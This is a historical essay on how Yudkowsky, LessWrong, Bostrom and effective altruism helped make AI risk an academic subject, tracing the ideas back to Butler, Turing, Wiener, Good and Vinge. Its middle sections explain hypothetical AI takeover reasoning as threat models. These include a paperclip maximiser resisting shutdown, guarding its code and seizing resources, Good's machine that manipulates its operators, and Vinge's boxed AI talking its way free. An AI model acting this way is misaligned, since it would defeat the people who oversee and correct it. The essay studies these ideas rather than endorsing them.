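# How far early online writing made AI risk an academic subject

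## The claim, the people and the period

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Around 2008, most people who had come across the idea knew it from science fiction, and the few who wrote about it seriously did so largely on blogs and mailing lists. By the 2020s, universities had centres for studying it, some of the best-known AI scientists had said they were worried about it, and governments held summits about it. People disagree about how much of that change is due to the early writers, above all the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the community around the website LessWrong. Their admirers say they built the field, while sceptics say people would have started to worry anyway because AI got better.

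The idea of AI risk had low standing in the 2000s, even among people who took threats to humanity seriously. The British astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book on such threats, *Our Final Century* (2003), in which he discussed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to exceed human understanding. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), Rees put them "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and likened their belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture.

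AI risk still had low standing well into the 2010s. In *the ai people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls covering a 2015 conference where nearly everyone wanted to talk about AI. He came away fearing that clever and generous people had lost themselves in "speculative concerns about a technology that didn't exist", and said so in an article for Vox. He reasoned partly that a real danger would have drawn in more than one small community. Computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists did, and insurers would be preparing for a shock, but neither was happening. Eleven years later he says his judgement was plainly wrong, though he now works for a foundation that funds AI safety research.

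In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared before the United Nations Security Council. Both said that no state or company could manage the risks of AI alone, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). That same month, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. President Trump, however, has dismissed the risk as a hoax.

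### The people and organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Until 2006, the institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. It later turned from trying to build such a machine to warning about what others might build.

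Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until it closed in 2024. Histories of the subject usually name Bostrom and Yudkowsky together, but Bostrom had a university post, students and access to academic publishers, while Yudkowsky had a small charity and an audience on the internet. It is therefore incomplete to say that outsiders persuaded academics to take up AI risk, because one of the two main figures was already an academic.

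LessWrong grew out of another blog, Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong in 2009. The people who read and argued on the two sites call themselves rationalists, a label that has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes or Spinoza. They share an interest in clear reasoning and, very often, in AI risk.

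Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with one's money and career, began separately. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) dates its first steps to 2007, when two finance professionals set up GiveWell to measure what charities achieve, and to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income towards relieving global poverty. Neither project involved AI. The movement took up AI later and became a main funder and recruiter for AI safety, the research field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz does much of his giving.

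"Early online writing" here means the essays, mailing-list posts, blog posts and self-published papers on AI risk that the rationalists and their forerunners wrote between roughly 1996 and 2014. The end date is a judgement call. Burden and colleagues date a new era of the field from shortly after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared and talent and funding were arriving. Most of the dates in the table come from *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

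| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes "Creating Friendly AI" |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes the thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paperclips |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
| 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias |
| 2008 | The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears, with a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky |
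| 2009 | LessWrong opens; MacAskill and Ord launch their giving pledge |
| 2012 | Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, begins its rapid rise |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico takes up safe and beneficial AI; OpenAI starts |
| 2016 | The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appears; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens; Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus |
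| 2017 | A conference at Asilomar, California, produces principles that several thousand AI researchers sign |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Twenty-eight countries sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit |
| 2024 | FHI closes |
| 2026 | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic address the UN Security Council |

The events after the 2012 row are hard to attribute because each has at least two possible explanations, the spread of the early writers' ideas and the sudden success of the technology they had been writing about. Burden and colleagues name both *Superintelligence* and deep learning as the rallying cry that brought in researchers and money, and they do not try to say how much each contributed.

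### What counts as academic acceptance

A subject has academic acceptance when it has peer-reviewed papers, university posts, courses, and established scholars who treat it as legitimate. AI risk had university posts from 2005, at FHI, years before it had much of the rest. It later gained the support of a prominent computer scientist, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

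Five years later, the field's position was still mixed. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a "nascent" research community with recent endorsements from Russell and Bostrom but no independent conference. It did have a regular place in the workshops and panels of the big AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022, so the public excitement that followed cannot explain whatever acceptance the field had in 2021. Deep learning, which had been advancing for nine years by then, may still explain a good deal of it.

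Academics can also accept AI risk as a subject without accepting its most alarming claim, just as a lecturer can teach a course on nuclear winter without expecting one. Many researchers who now publish on AI safety study how reliable present systems are and hold no strong view about extinction.

Academic papers now often include a sentence or two on the field's origins, and these accounts tend to agree. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2025), the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the intellectual roots of early work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to the same two men. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a far more hostile paper, describes a community that developed mainly outside academia.

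This is decent evidence that scholars now regard Yudkowsky as a founder, but weaker evidence that he was one, since none of these papers is a study of the history, and an origin story in a background section can easily pass from one paper to the next. In the same paragraph, *Studying People to Study AI* also traces the field to older work in safety engineering and the ethics of technology, and dates its formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use, which raises the two-cause problem again.

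### The competing claims

The boldest claim of credit comes from the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers to come out of the rationalist community. In *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Alexander (2023) answered critics who blamed the movement for two recent embarrassments, the fraud of its donor Sam Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. His list of the movement's achievements includes "Founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing". He wrote that the field had since been endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Altman, Bill Gates and hundreds of others, who had urged policymakers to take it seriously.

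Alexander counted an achievement on his list as the movement's own if effective altruists had either paid for it or done the work. He also admitted to "slightly conflating" effective altruism, rationalism and what he called AI doomerism, because separating them was hard work. The claim can only be true of this merged group, since effective altruism itself took shape around 2009, when MIRI was nine years old and FHI four. Even for the merged group, the claim doesn't establish whether Hinton, who later endorsed the field, did so because of its arguments or because of what he saw neural networks doing.

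A few days later Alexander published a correction, entry 57 (dated 4 December 2023) of *Mistakes*, his public list of errors. It withdraws one sentence, in which he had doubted that the movement's failures cancelled out the good of saving even a single life. A friend had persuaded him that this was unfair, given the billions of dollars the fraud destroyed. He has not withdrawn the claim about AI safety, although the correction is sometimes taken to cover more than that one sentence.

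In a rival account, the rationalists supplied the basic ideas, some of which they had inherited from the Extropians, a circle of futurists in the 1990s. Effective altruism was a largely separate philosophical movement that appealed to some rationalists and joined the discussion after those ideas were in place. On this account, people who praise or attack effective altruists for the worry about AI have picked the wrong group.

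The dates and some testimony favour this version. The Standard notes that effective altruism's focus on AI owes much to the neighbouring community around Yudkowsky. When Matthews went to the 2015 conference, he had already written about effective altruism for the *Washington Post*, and he still thought of its members as the people who bought bednets and campaigned against battery cages. But turning the ideas into a field took money for salaries, fellowships and research institutes. The rationalists mostly did not have that money, and after 2016 a large share of it came from effective altruists.

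By 2026 the claim of credit had also become an accusation. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser outside the government. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the builders. Amodei denies being a member of the movement. Alexander, who had good reason to claim him as a member, wrote in a 2023 footnote that he could not tell whether Amodei was one.

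A defender of the movement and its political enemies tell nearly the same causal story. Their agreement should not count as corroboration, because both have a motive to exaggerate the movement's influence. A defender wants the movement to have achieved something large, and an opponent gains if the public sees a widespread fear as the product of a small and odd sect.

Sceptics say that the early writers made little difference. A commenter named Henry argued this in reply to Matthews. He said the idea of machines turning on their makers was already widespread in the culture, through films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Once language models became impressive, he argued, the Pope and the United Nations might have said the same things without the movement. Henry concedes that he knows little about what AI safety researchers do, and his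 argument is weakened by the fact that films made the fear familiar for decades without producing a research field. Still, whether the same things would have happened without the movement is the right question to put to Alexander, because his list doesn't address it.

### Three tests of credit

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "credit", which can mean at least three things. Each calls for its own evidence.

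The priority test identifies who stated an idea first. If a daughter suggests in March that the family spend the summer in Wales, and an uncle suggests it in June, the daughter has priority, even if nobody listened to her. Dated publications settle most priority questions.

A piece of writing passes the transmission test if a documented path connects it to a later person or event. The evidence can be a citation, an acknowledgement, a letter, or a person's own statement that a certain essay changed their mind. Similar ideas alone are not enough, because the later person may have learnt them elsewhere. Personal statements are valuable but need care, because people remember events as neater than they were, and those who read the same essay and were unmoved seldom write about it.

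The counterfactual test is to work out what would have happened, and when, if the writing had not existed. The answer is usually a length of time. If a friend wakes you at ten to seven and your alarm was set for seven, your friend did wake you, but the difference was ten minutes. This is the hardest test to apply, because nobody can observe the world without the writing. A few years' head start could matter a lot if the technology is moving fast. One person who replied to Henry argued that it was better to have the work sooner, even where it would have happened eventually.

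A writer can pass the test of priority but fail the test of transmission. The American legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of advanced AI at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" appeared three years earlier, so he has priority on the points they share. But according to *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI itself concluded in 2013 that Posner's analysis appeared to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The evidence on the counterfactual test is mixed, because a capable outsider could reach much the same worry alone, but no field formed around Posner's book.

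### Writing, and the things that travelled with it

The early writers also ran institutes, held conferences, introduced people to one another and asked rich readers for money. Suppose a software entrepreneur reads a blog post and gives to a research institute, the institute hires a graduate, and the graduate's paper persuades a professor. The professor may never have heard of the post, and the later steps would not have happened without the donation. The post deserves credit for changing the entrepreneur's mind, but only some of the credit for what followed. If someone came to the subject through a job offer or a friend and read the essays afterwards, the credit belongs to the job or the friend.

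Research on the AI safety community gives these other channels a lot of weight. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They traced its influence to close-knit networks and a shared jargon, among other things, and found that it relied heavily on trust and reputation. Some of that influence came through writing, including forum posts and probably the texts where the jargon originated, but prizes worked through money and networks through personal contact. These channels can be hard to separate. The main panel at the 2015 conference put Bostrom and Russell on stage with Elon Musk, and someone whose mind changed that day might truthfully credit a book, a speaker or a conversation in the corridor.

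The three tests do not show whether the early writers were right, since false ideas such as astrology have also spread widely. Crediting these writers with influence is not praise either. *Whose Safety?* treats the field's descent from rationalism and effective altruism as grounds for suspicion, and cites an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that ties those movements to the history of eugenics.

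Some of the sharpest doubts come from within effective altruism. Pablo (2023) shared Alexander's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter named elifland questioned whether several of its AI entries were good things. Effective altruists had helped to develop the training method behind ChatGPT and to found Anthropic, and people who fear AI disagree about whether either made the world safer. Another commenter, writing under Matthews's essay, suggested that early talk of powerful AI may have helped to start the race between companies sooner and intensify it. If so, the early writers bear more responsibility for that race the more influence they had.

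## Which ideas the early writers inherited and which they added

For the priority test, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) is a good guide to the older texts. It lists the first appearance he could find of each important idea about AI as a catastrophic risk, from 1863 to 1993. Muehlhauser worked at MIRI and posted the list on LessWrong, where many readers would have been happy to credit Yudkowsky with all of these ideas. When one reader doubted that the history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that it might reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

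The list stops before Yudkowsky had published anything, so it covers only what the early writers could have inherited. Muehlhauser also describes old works in later terms. He finds "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's phrase, in a 1947 story, but anyone who knows the later theory will spot the idea there more easily than the first readers could have. The original texts are a better guide than the list to which writers made an argument and which only told a story.

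### The older warnings

The earliest text on the list is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that appeared in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He suggested that machines develop as species do, except that their usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Because people keep making machines more powerful and more self-regulating, he argued, machines will one day rule the world and keep us as we keep horses and dogs. He thought they would treat us rather well, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He then called for the destruction of every machine. The letter also considers the prospects of a "fertile union between two steam engines", so it is hard to tell how far he was joking.

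Butler imagined people losing control to machines, but his machines have no aims that might clash with ours. They gain power slowly because people find them useful, and nobody dies. Extinction came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human being but one.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, shifted the worry from machinery to intelligence. In 1951 he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, we should feel greatly humbled as a species, and the harm he dwelt on in that passage was to human pride. Turing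 described both a takeover and an off switch, but he did not explain why a machine would want control or what it would do with it.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how a machine could do harm by carrying out its instructions. He gave the argument as a lecture in December 1959 and published it in *Science* in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper began with programs that learnt to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Such a program finds strategies its designer did not foresee. It also works faster than people can follow, so it may already have done harm by the time they understand what it is doing.

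Wiener's examples resemble those on LessWrong. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine that trains for nuclear war on a war game may win on points but lose the country if the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money after his son dies in a factory accident. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

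This is very close to the modern alignment problem, and a later LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes the strong overlap with the site's themes. But Wiener's machines do not resist being turned off. The bottle factory ruins its owner only because he notices too late to turn it off. Wiener came closer to the idea of resistance when he observed that a slave cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He supported this with the analogy of a clever Greek slave who manages his Roman master, but did not explain why a machine with a fixed purpose would behave the same way.

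### Good and Vinge on runaway intelligence

The idea that later writers borrowed most openly was the intelligence explosion, which came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Good lectured on it at IBM in December 1958, and IBM issued the text the next June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Later writers usually cite his 1965 paper instead, and Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, dates the idea to talks Good gave in 1962. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes from the 1959 text, a machine designs a better machine, an "explosion" follows, and the outcome is either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good added that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

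Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby Newton, and teaching it about its own construction so that it could design its successor. His widely quoted version of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

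Good said that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose each machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself. The tenth successor is almost 58 times as capable as the first machine. If the gain instead halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never reach two and a half times the ability of the first. Good did not address this. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Yudkowsky, opens with Good's paragraph. Yudkowsky's contribution on this point was to treat how much each improvement helps produce the next as an open problem.

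Good was hopeful in 1965, when he opened a paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Five years later he was warier, and proposed an association to study the machine's implications and the safeguards, which he hoped people would have discussed thoroughly by 1980. *History of AI Risk Thought* (pedrochaves et al.) notes that they had not. Good's 1970 paper also explained why switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or locked up. He concluded that we must watch the machine's "motivation", as we do with politicians. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his 1965 opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back. He wrote this in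 a biographical note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it out there, and Barrat learnt of it from Good's former assistant after Good's death.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought these ideas to a wider public. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result. He thought that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. This criticism is fair to the 1965 paper, but less fair to the passages from 1959 and 1970.

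Vinge added arguments against the obvious safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and using only their results. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over the years, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because a machine safe enough to trust would be less able than one without the rules, and competition would favour the dangerous model. He did not say what the machines would be trying to achieve. He thought their arrival was inevitable if it was possible at all, and he spent much of the essay on another route to superhuman intelligence, in which people use computers to raise their own.

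The rationalists acknowledged these debts. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky and Vinge among those who had discussed the question before them. Both papers came from Yudkowsky's own institute, and they show that he did not invent the fear of superintelligence.

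### The Extropians mailing list

Much of the discussion between Vinge's essay and the founding of MIRI took place by email. The Extropians, futurists who looked forward to longer lives, greater intelligence and settlements in space, opened their mailing list in 1991. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson wrote there, as did Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build human-level AI. Muehlhauser credits the list with many important new ideas that these writers later developed in public.

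It is hard to sort ideas into "community" and "academic" ones because the same few dozen people were behind both. In the late 1990s Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy, Hanson was moving from computing into economics, and Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager, and they were reading one another's emails. Suppose members of the mailing list argue over an idea for a month, and four years later one of them, now at a university, puts it in a paper. A historian who follows citations will call the idea academic, because scholars cite papers and seldom cite mailing lists. A historian who reads the list's archive will say the idea came from the internet.

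Part of the archive is also not public. According to Muehlhauser, subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and nobody could publish them without asking everyone involved. He said the public record begins in 1998. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that the surviving archive has posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. About five years of discussion are still closed to outsiders, so the earliest known statement of an idea from the decade after 1991 may only be the earliest one that anyone can look up.

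### From hastening AI to Friendly AI

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite of the view that later made him known, and wanted to bring about superintelligence about as fast as possible. He expected that a mind much wiser than ours would work out what was right and do it, so he thought delay was more dangerous than haste. Around 2000 and 2001 he gave up that assumption. If a machine could be extremely clever and still not care about people, somebody would have to make it care, and learn how to do so before it became too powerful to correct.

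"Creating Friendly AI" (2001) was Yudkowsky's first long attempt at the problem. It defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, benevolent and beneficial to humanity. Good had already said that machines should have the aim of serving us, and Isaac Asimov had written laws for fictional robots in the 1940s. Yudkowsky asked how such an aim could survive in a machine that rewrites itself, when the people who specified the aim had probably made mistakes. As Burden and colleagues describe the design, the AI's main goal is to become friendlier, and it treats its current idea of friendliness as a guess to be revised as evidence comes in. An AI that treats its rules as an attempt to capture what the programmers meant has a reason to accept their corrections, whereas an AI with fixed rules has no such reason, because by those rules the correction is a mistake.

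Yudkowsky now regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete, so few people would defend the details. But he had turned a warning into a design problem that other people could work on, and they could learn from their mistakes. His institute took longer to give up building such a machine, and Burden and colleagues cannot say exactly when it did.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, addresses whose values a powerful AI should follow and in what form. People often ask for things they would not want if they knew more. Someone who asks for a glass of water, unaware that the tap is contaminated, wants a drink but not that water. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where those wishes agree. He offered this as a philosophy of design rather than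 a blueprint, and it leaves large questions open, such as how much agreement is enough and whether people who knew more would disagree more.

Yudkowsky's proposal also had forerunners. Good suggested in 1982 that, since philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, we might build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answer. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, worried in an afterword to a Vinge story that people would find it hard to tell machines what they really wanted. Pedrochaves and colleagues see a close likeness between this worry and Yudkowsky's proposal. Unlike Minsky, though, Yudkowsky suggested a procedure for dealing with the difficulty.

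He thought a procedure was necessary because human values are complex. People care about many things, including happiness, freedom, friendship, novelty and fairness, and no short rule captures them all. A rule that leaves one out may do terrible harm if something powerful enough follows it. For example, a machine that maximised pleasant experience but ignored novelty might find the single best moment and replay it to everyone forever.

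Muehlhauser credits Jack Williamson with having this idea first, in his story "With Folded Hands" (1947). In the story, machines ordered to serve, obey and guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Williamson saw that a kind-sounding rule could have horrific results, but a story about one bad rule does not establish that all short rules are bad. Yudkowsky made that general claim in essays and papers between 2008 and 2011.

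### How the paperclip example works

Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003. In it, a very capable AI has one goal, to make as many paperclips as it can. It finds that it could make far more by turning the Earth, with everyone on it, into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop people from interfering. Wiener had described the same mistake in 1960, using the example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner's business.

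Bostrom explained why such an intelligent machine would go on caring about paperclips with an idea he named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that gets better at planning will make more paperclips, but better planning would not lead it to conclude that paperclips are pointless.

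Some philosophers believe that any fully rational being would recognise certain moral truths and act on them, so they can object that a real superintelligence would reject an immoral goal. Bostrom's definition of intelligence avoids much of this objection, because a machine with enormous skill at planning would be dangerous whether or not philosophers called it intelligent. A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely, and that depends on how people build and train the machines.

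In 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro provided most of the explanation for why a machine with the goal of making paperclips would come into conflict with people. He argued that a system pursuing nearly any goal will tend to preserve itself, improve itself, acquire resources, act rationally and resist changes to its goal. He called these tendencies the basic AI drives. Nobody has to program them, because they help the system achieve whatever goal it has. Bostrom developed this into the idea of instrumental convergence.

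The steps are easy to follow with some numbers. Say the machine makes a billion paperclips a year.

- If its owners switch it off after one year, there will be a billion paperclips. If it runs for fifty years there will be fifty billion, so it does better by its own measure if it prevents them from switching it off. It needs no fear of death.
- If its programmers give it a new goal, such as making staples, there will be hardly any more paperclips. It therefore does better if it keeps them away from its code.
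- With more steel, energy and computing power it could make far more than a billion a year, so it does better by acquiring them.
- People use steel, energy and land, and they are also the ones who might switch it off. They are a cost and a threat to the paperclip total, even though the machine has nothing against them.

Every step of the argument still works if we replace paperclips with postage stamps or digits of pi, which is what "convergence" means. Orthogonality says that a clever machine need not have good goals, and convergence explains why so many of the other goals it could have would lead to the same struggle for control. The argument needs both claims, because a reader who accepts only orthogonality might expect a machine with an odd but harmless goal, and one who accepts only convergence might expect a machine that gathers power and then uses it well.

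Burden and colleagues go through Bostrom's argument that asking the machine for less would not solve the problem. Suppose its task is to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It makes them but cannot be completely certain of its count. If it is 99.9999% sure, counting again would make it 99.99999% sure. The gain is tiny, but the machine has no other goal, so it counts again and then looks for material to build better counting equipment. Eventually it turns the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

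All this assumes that an advanced AI would behave like a perfect maximiser, pursuing one measure of success to the limit. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way, and they leave open whether a superintelligence would. Someone who rejects the assumption can still accept, as Wiener did, that a badly chosen goal is dangerous, but has less reason to expect that the machine would use the whole planet to pursue it.

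### Who has priority

The table lists the earliest known statement of each idea, then the people who turned it into an argument and those who spread it. The last column is the most debatable.

| Idea | Earliest known statement | Made precise by | Made widely known by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take control from humanity | Butler, 1863 | Turing, 1951, in part | Science fiction |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, lecture of 1958 | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 |
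| A machine carries out the wrong purpose | Williamson, 1947, in fiction | Wiener, 1960 | Bostrom, through the paperclip example |
| Human values are too complex for a short rule | Williamson, 1947, in fiction | Yudkowsky, 2008–2011 | Yudkowsky |
| AI should follow our improved wishes | Hints in Good, 1982, and Minsky, 1984 | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Yudkowsky |
| Most goals lead to self-defence and a hunt for resources | Science fiction by 1977 | Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom |
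| Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Disputed | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky |

Several of these entries are open to challenge. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, said in 1949 that above a certain complexity machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Muehlhauser considers this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But von Neumann was talking about complexity, not intelligence, so Good still gets credit for the idea.

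Muehlhauser's candidate for the origin of the drives is Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program learns to protect itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death. But in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, nine years earlier, the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and gives the importance of the mission as its reason. The paperclip argument also has a precursor, with a nobler goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook credits Minsky with suggesting that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

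The orthogonality thesis is the hardest idea to attribute. Bostrom named it and gave it its standard form, but Yudkowsky had stopped believing around 2001 that great intelligence brings good goals with it, and he had argued for something like the thesis for a decade before Bostrom's paper. Both men were on the same mailing list, so publication dates alone are not enough to establish who influenced whom.

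The early writers inherited the general warning. By 1970, others had already warned in print that machines might outthink us, pursue the wrong purpose and prevent us from switching them off. But these points were scattered across different works, and no one had combined them into an argument for how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom did that between about 2001 and 2012. They also turned the danger into a research problem by asking what one would have to build into a machine to avoid it.

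In his 1970 remarks about the power supply, Good could only advise people to watch the machine's motivation. Some 45 years later, Nate Soares of MIRI and several colleagues treated the off switch as a mathematical problem. As Burden and colleagues summarise the result, a machine will resist being shut down if it values shutdown too little, and will try to make people press the button if it values shutdown too much. If it values shutting down and staying on equally, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go extremely well. Nobody had a solution, but other researchers could now check the reasoning and look for one.

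Several people made these additions, and only Yudkowsky was a self-taught internet writer. Bostrom and Omohundro both had academic backgrounds, and Omohundro had been a professor of computer science. LessWrong has an even weaker claim to priority, because Friendly AI, the paperclip example, Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the basic drives had all appeared before the website opened in 2009.

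## How web essays became academic philosophy

By 2004 Yudkowsky had put his main proposals about AI on the web, where scholars had little reason to cite them. He had no academic post, and John Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he never attended college. He got into scholarly print in 2008, when Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one on the errors people make when they judge large risks and one on AI.

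### The 2008 chapter

Much of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is about how people misjudge AI. In a draft from two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, but someone might press it believing it did something else.

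One source of error is anthropomorphism, or expecting human qualities in nonhuman things. On the covers of old science fiction magazines, bug-eyed aliens carried off women in torn dresses, and Yudkowsky thought the artists had probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He also described an experiment by Barrett and Keil, who gave people stories about an imaginary superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. People still pictured it as rather like a person, though less so than when the same stories were about God.

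If we cannot predict an AI by imagining ourselves in its place, we need another method, and Yudkowsky borrowed one from bridge-building. Engineers cannot predict how every possible structure will behave, but they can design a particular bridge and show that it will carry 30 tons. He wanted AI researchers to choose designs they understood equally well. He feared that they would instead combine algorithms that happened to work and expect the result to be friendly without knowing why it should be. He saw earlier wishful thinking in the belief that neural networks trained by backpropagation (a way of adjusting a network to reduce its errors) would be intelligent, and he likened that belief to alchemy. Deep learning later succeeded using backpropagation, which he had underrated. But its success also produced the situation he feared, because people train these networks without understanding in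 detail how they work.

Yudkowsky's regular readers already knew many of these ideas. When he announced the draft online, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from "Creating Friendly AI" to it. The chapter used Bill Hibbard's earlier proposal for safe AI as an example of technical failure, and he replied on his own web page. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network.

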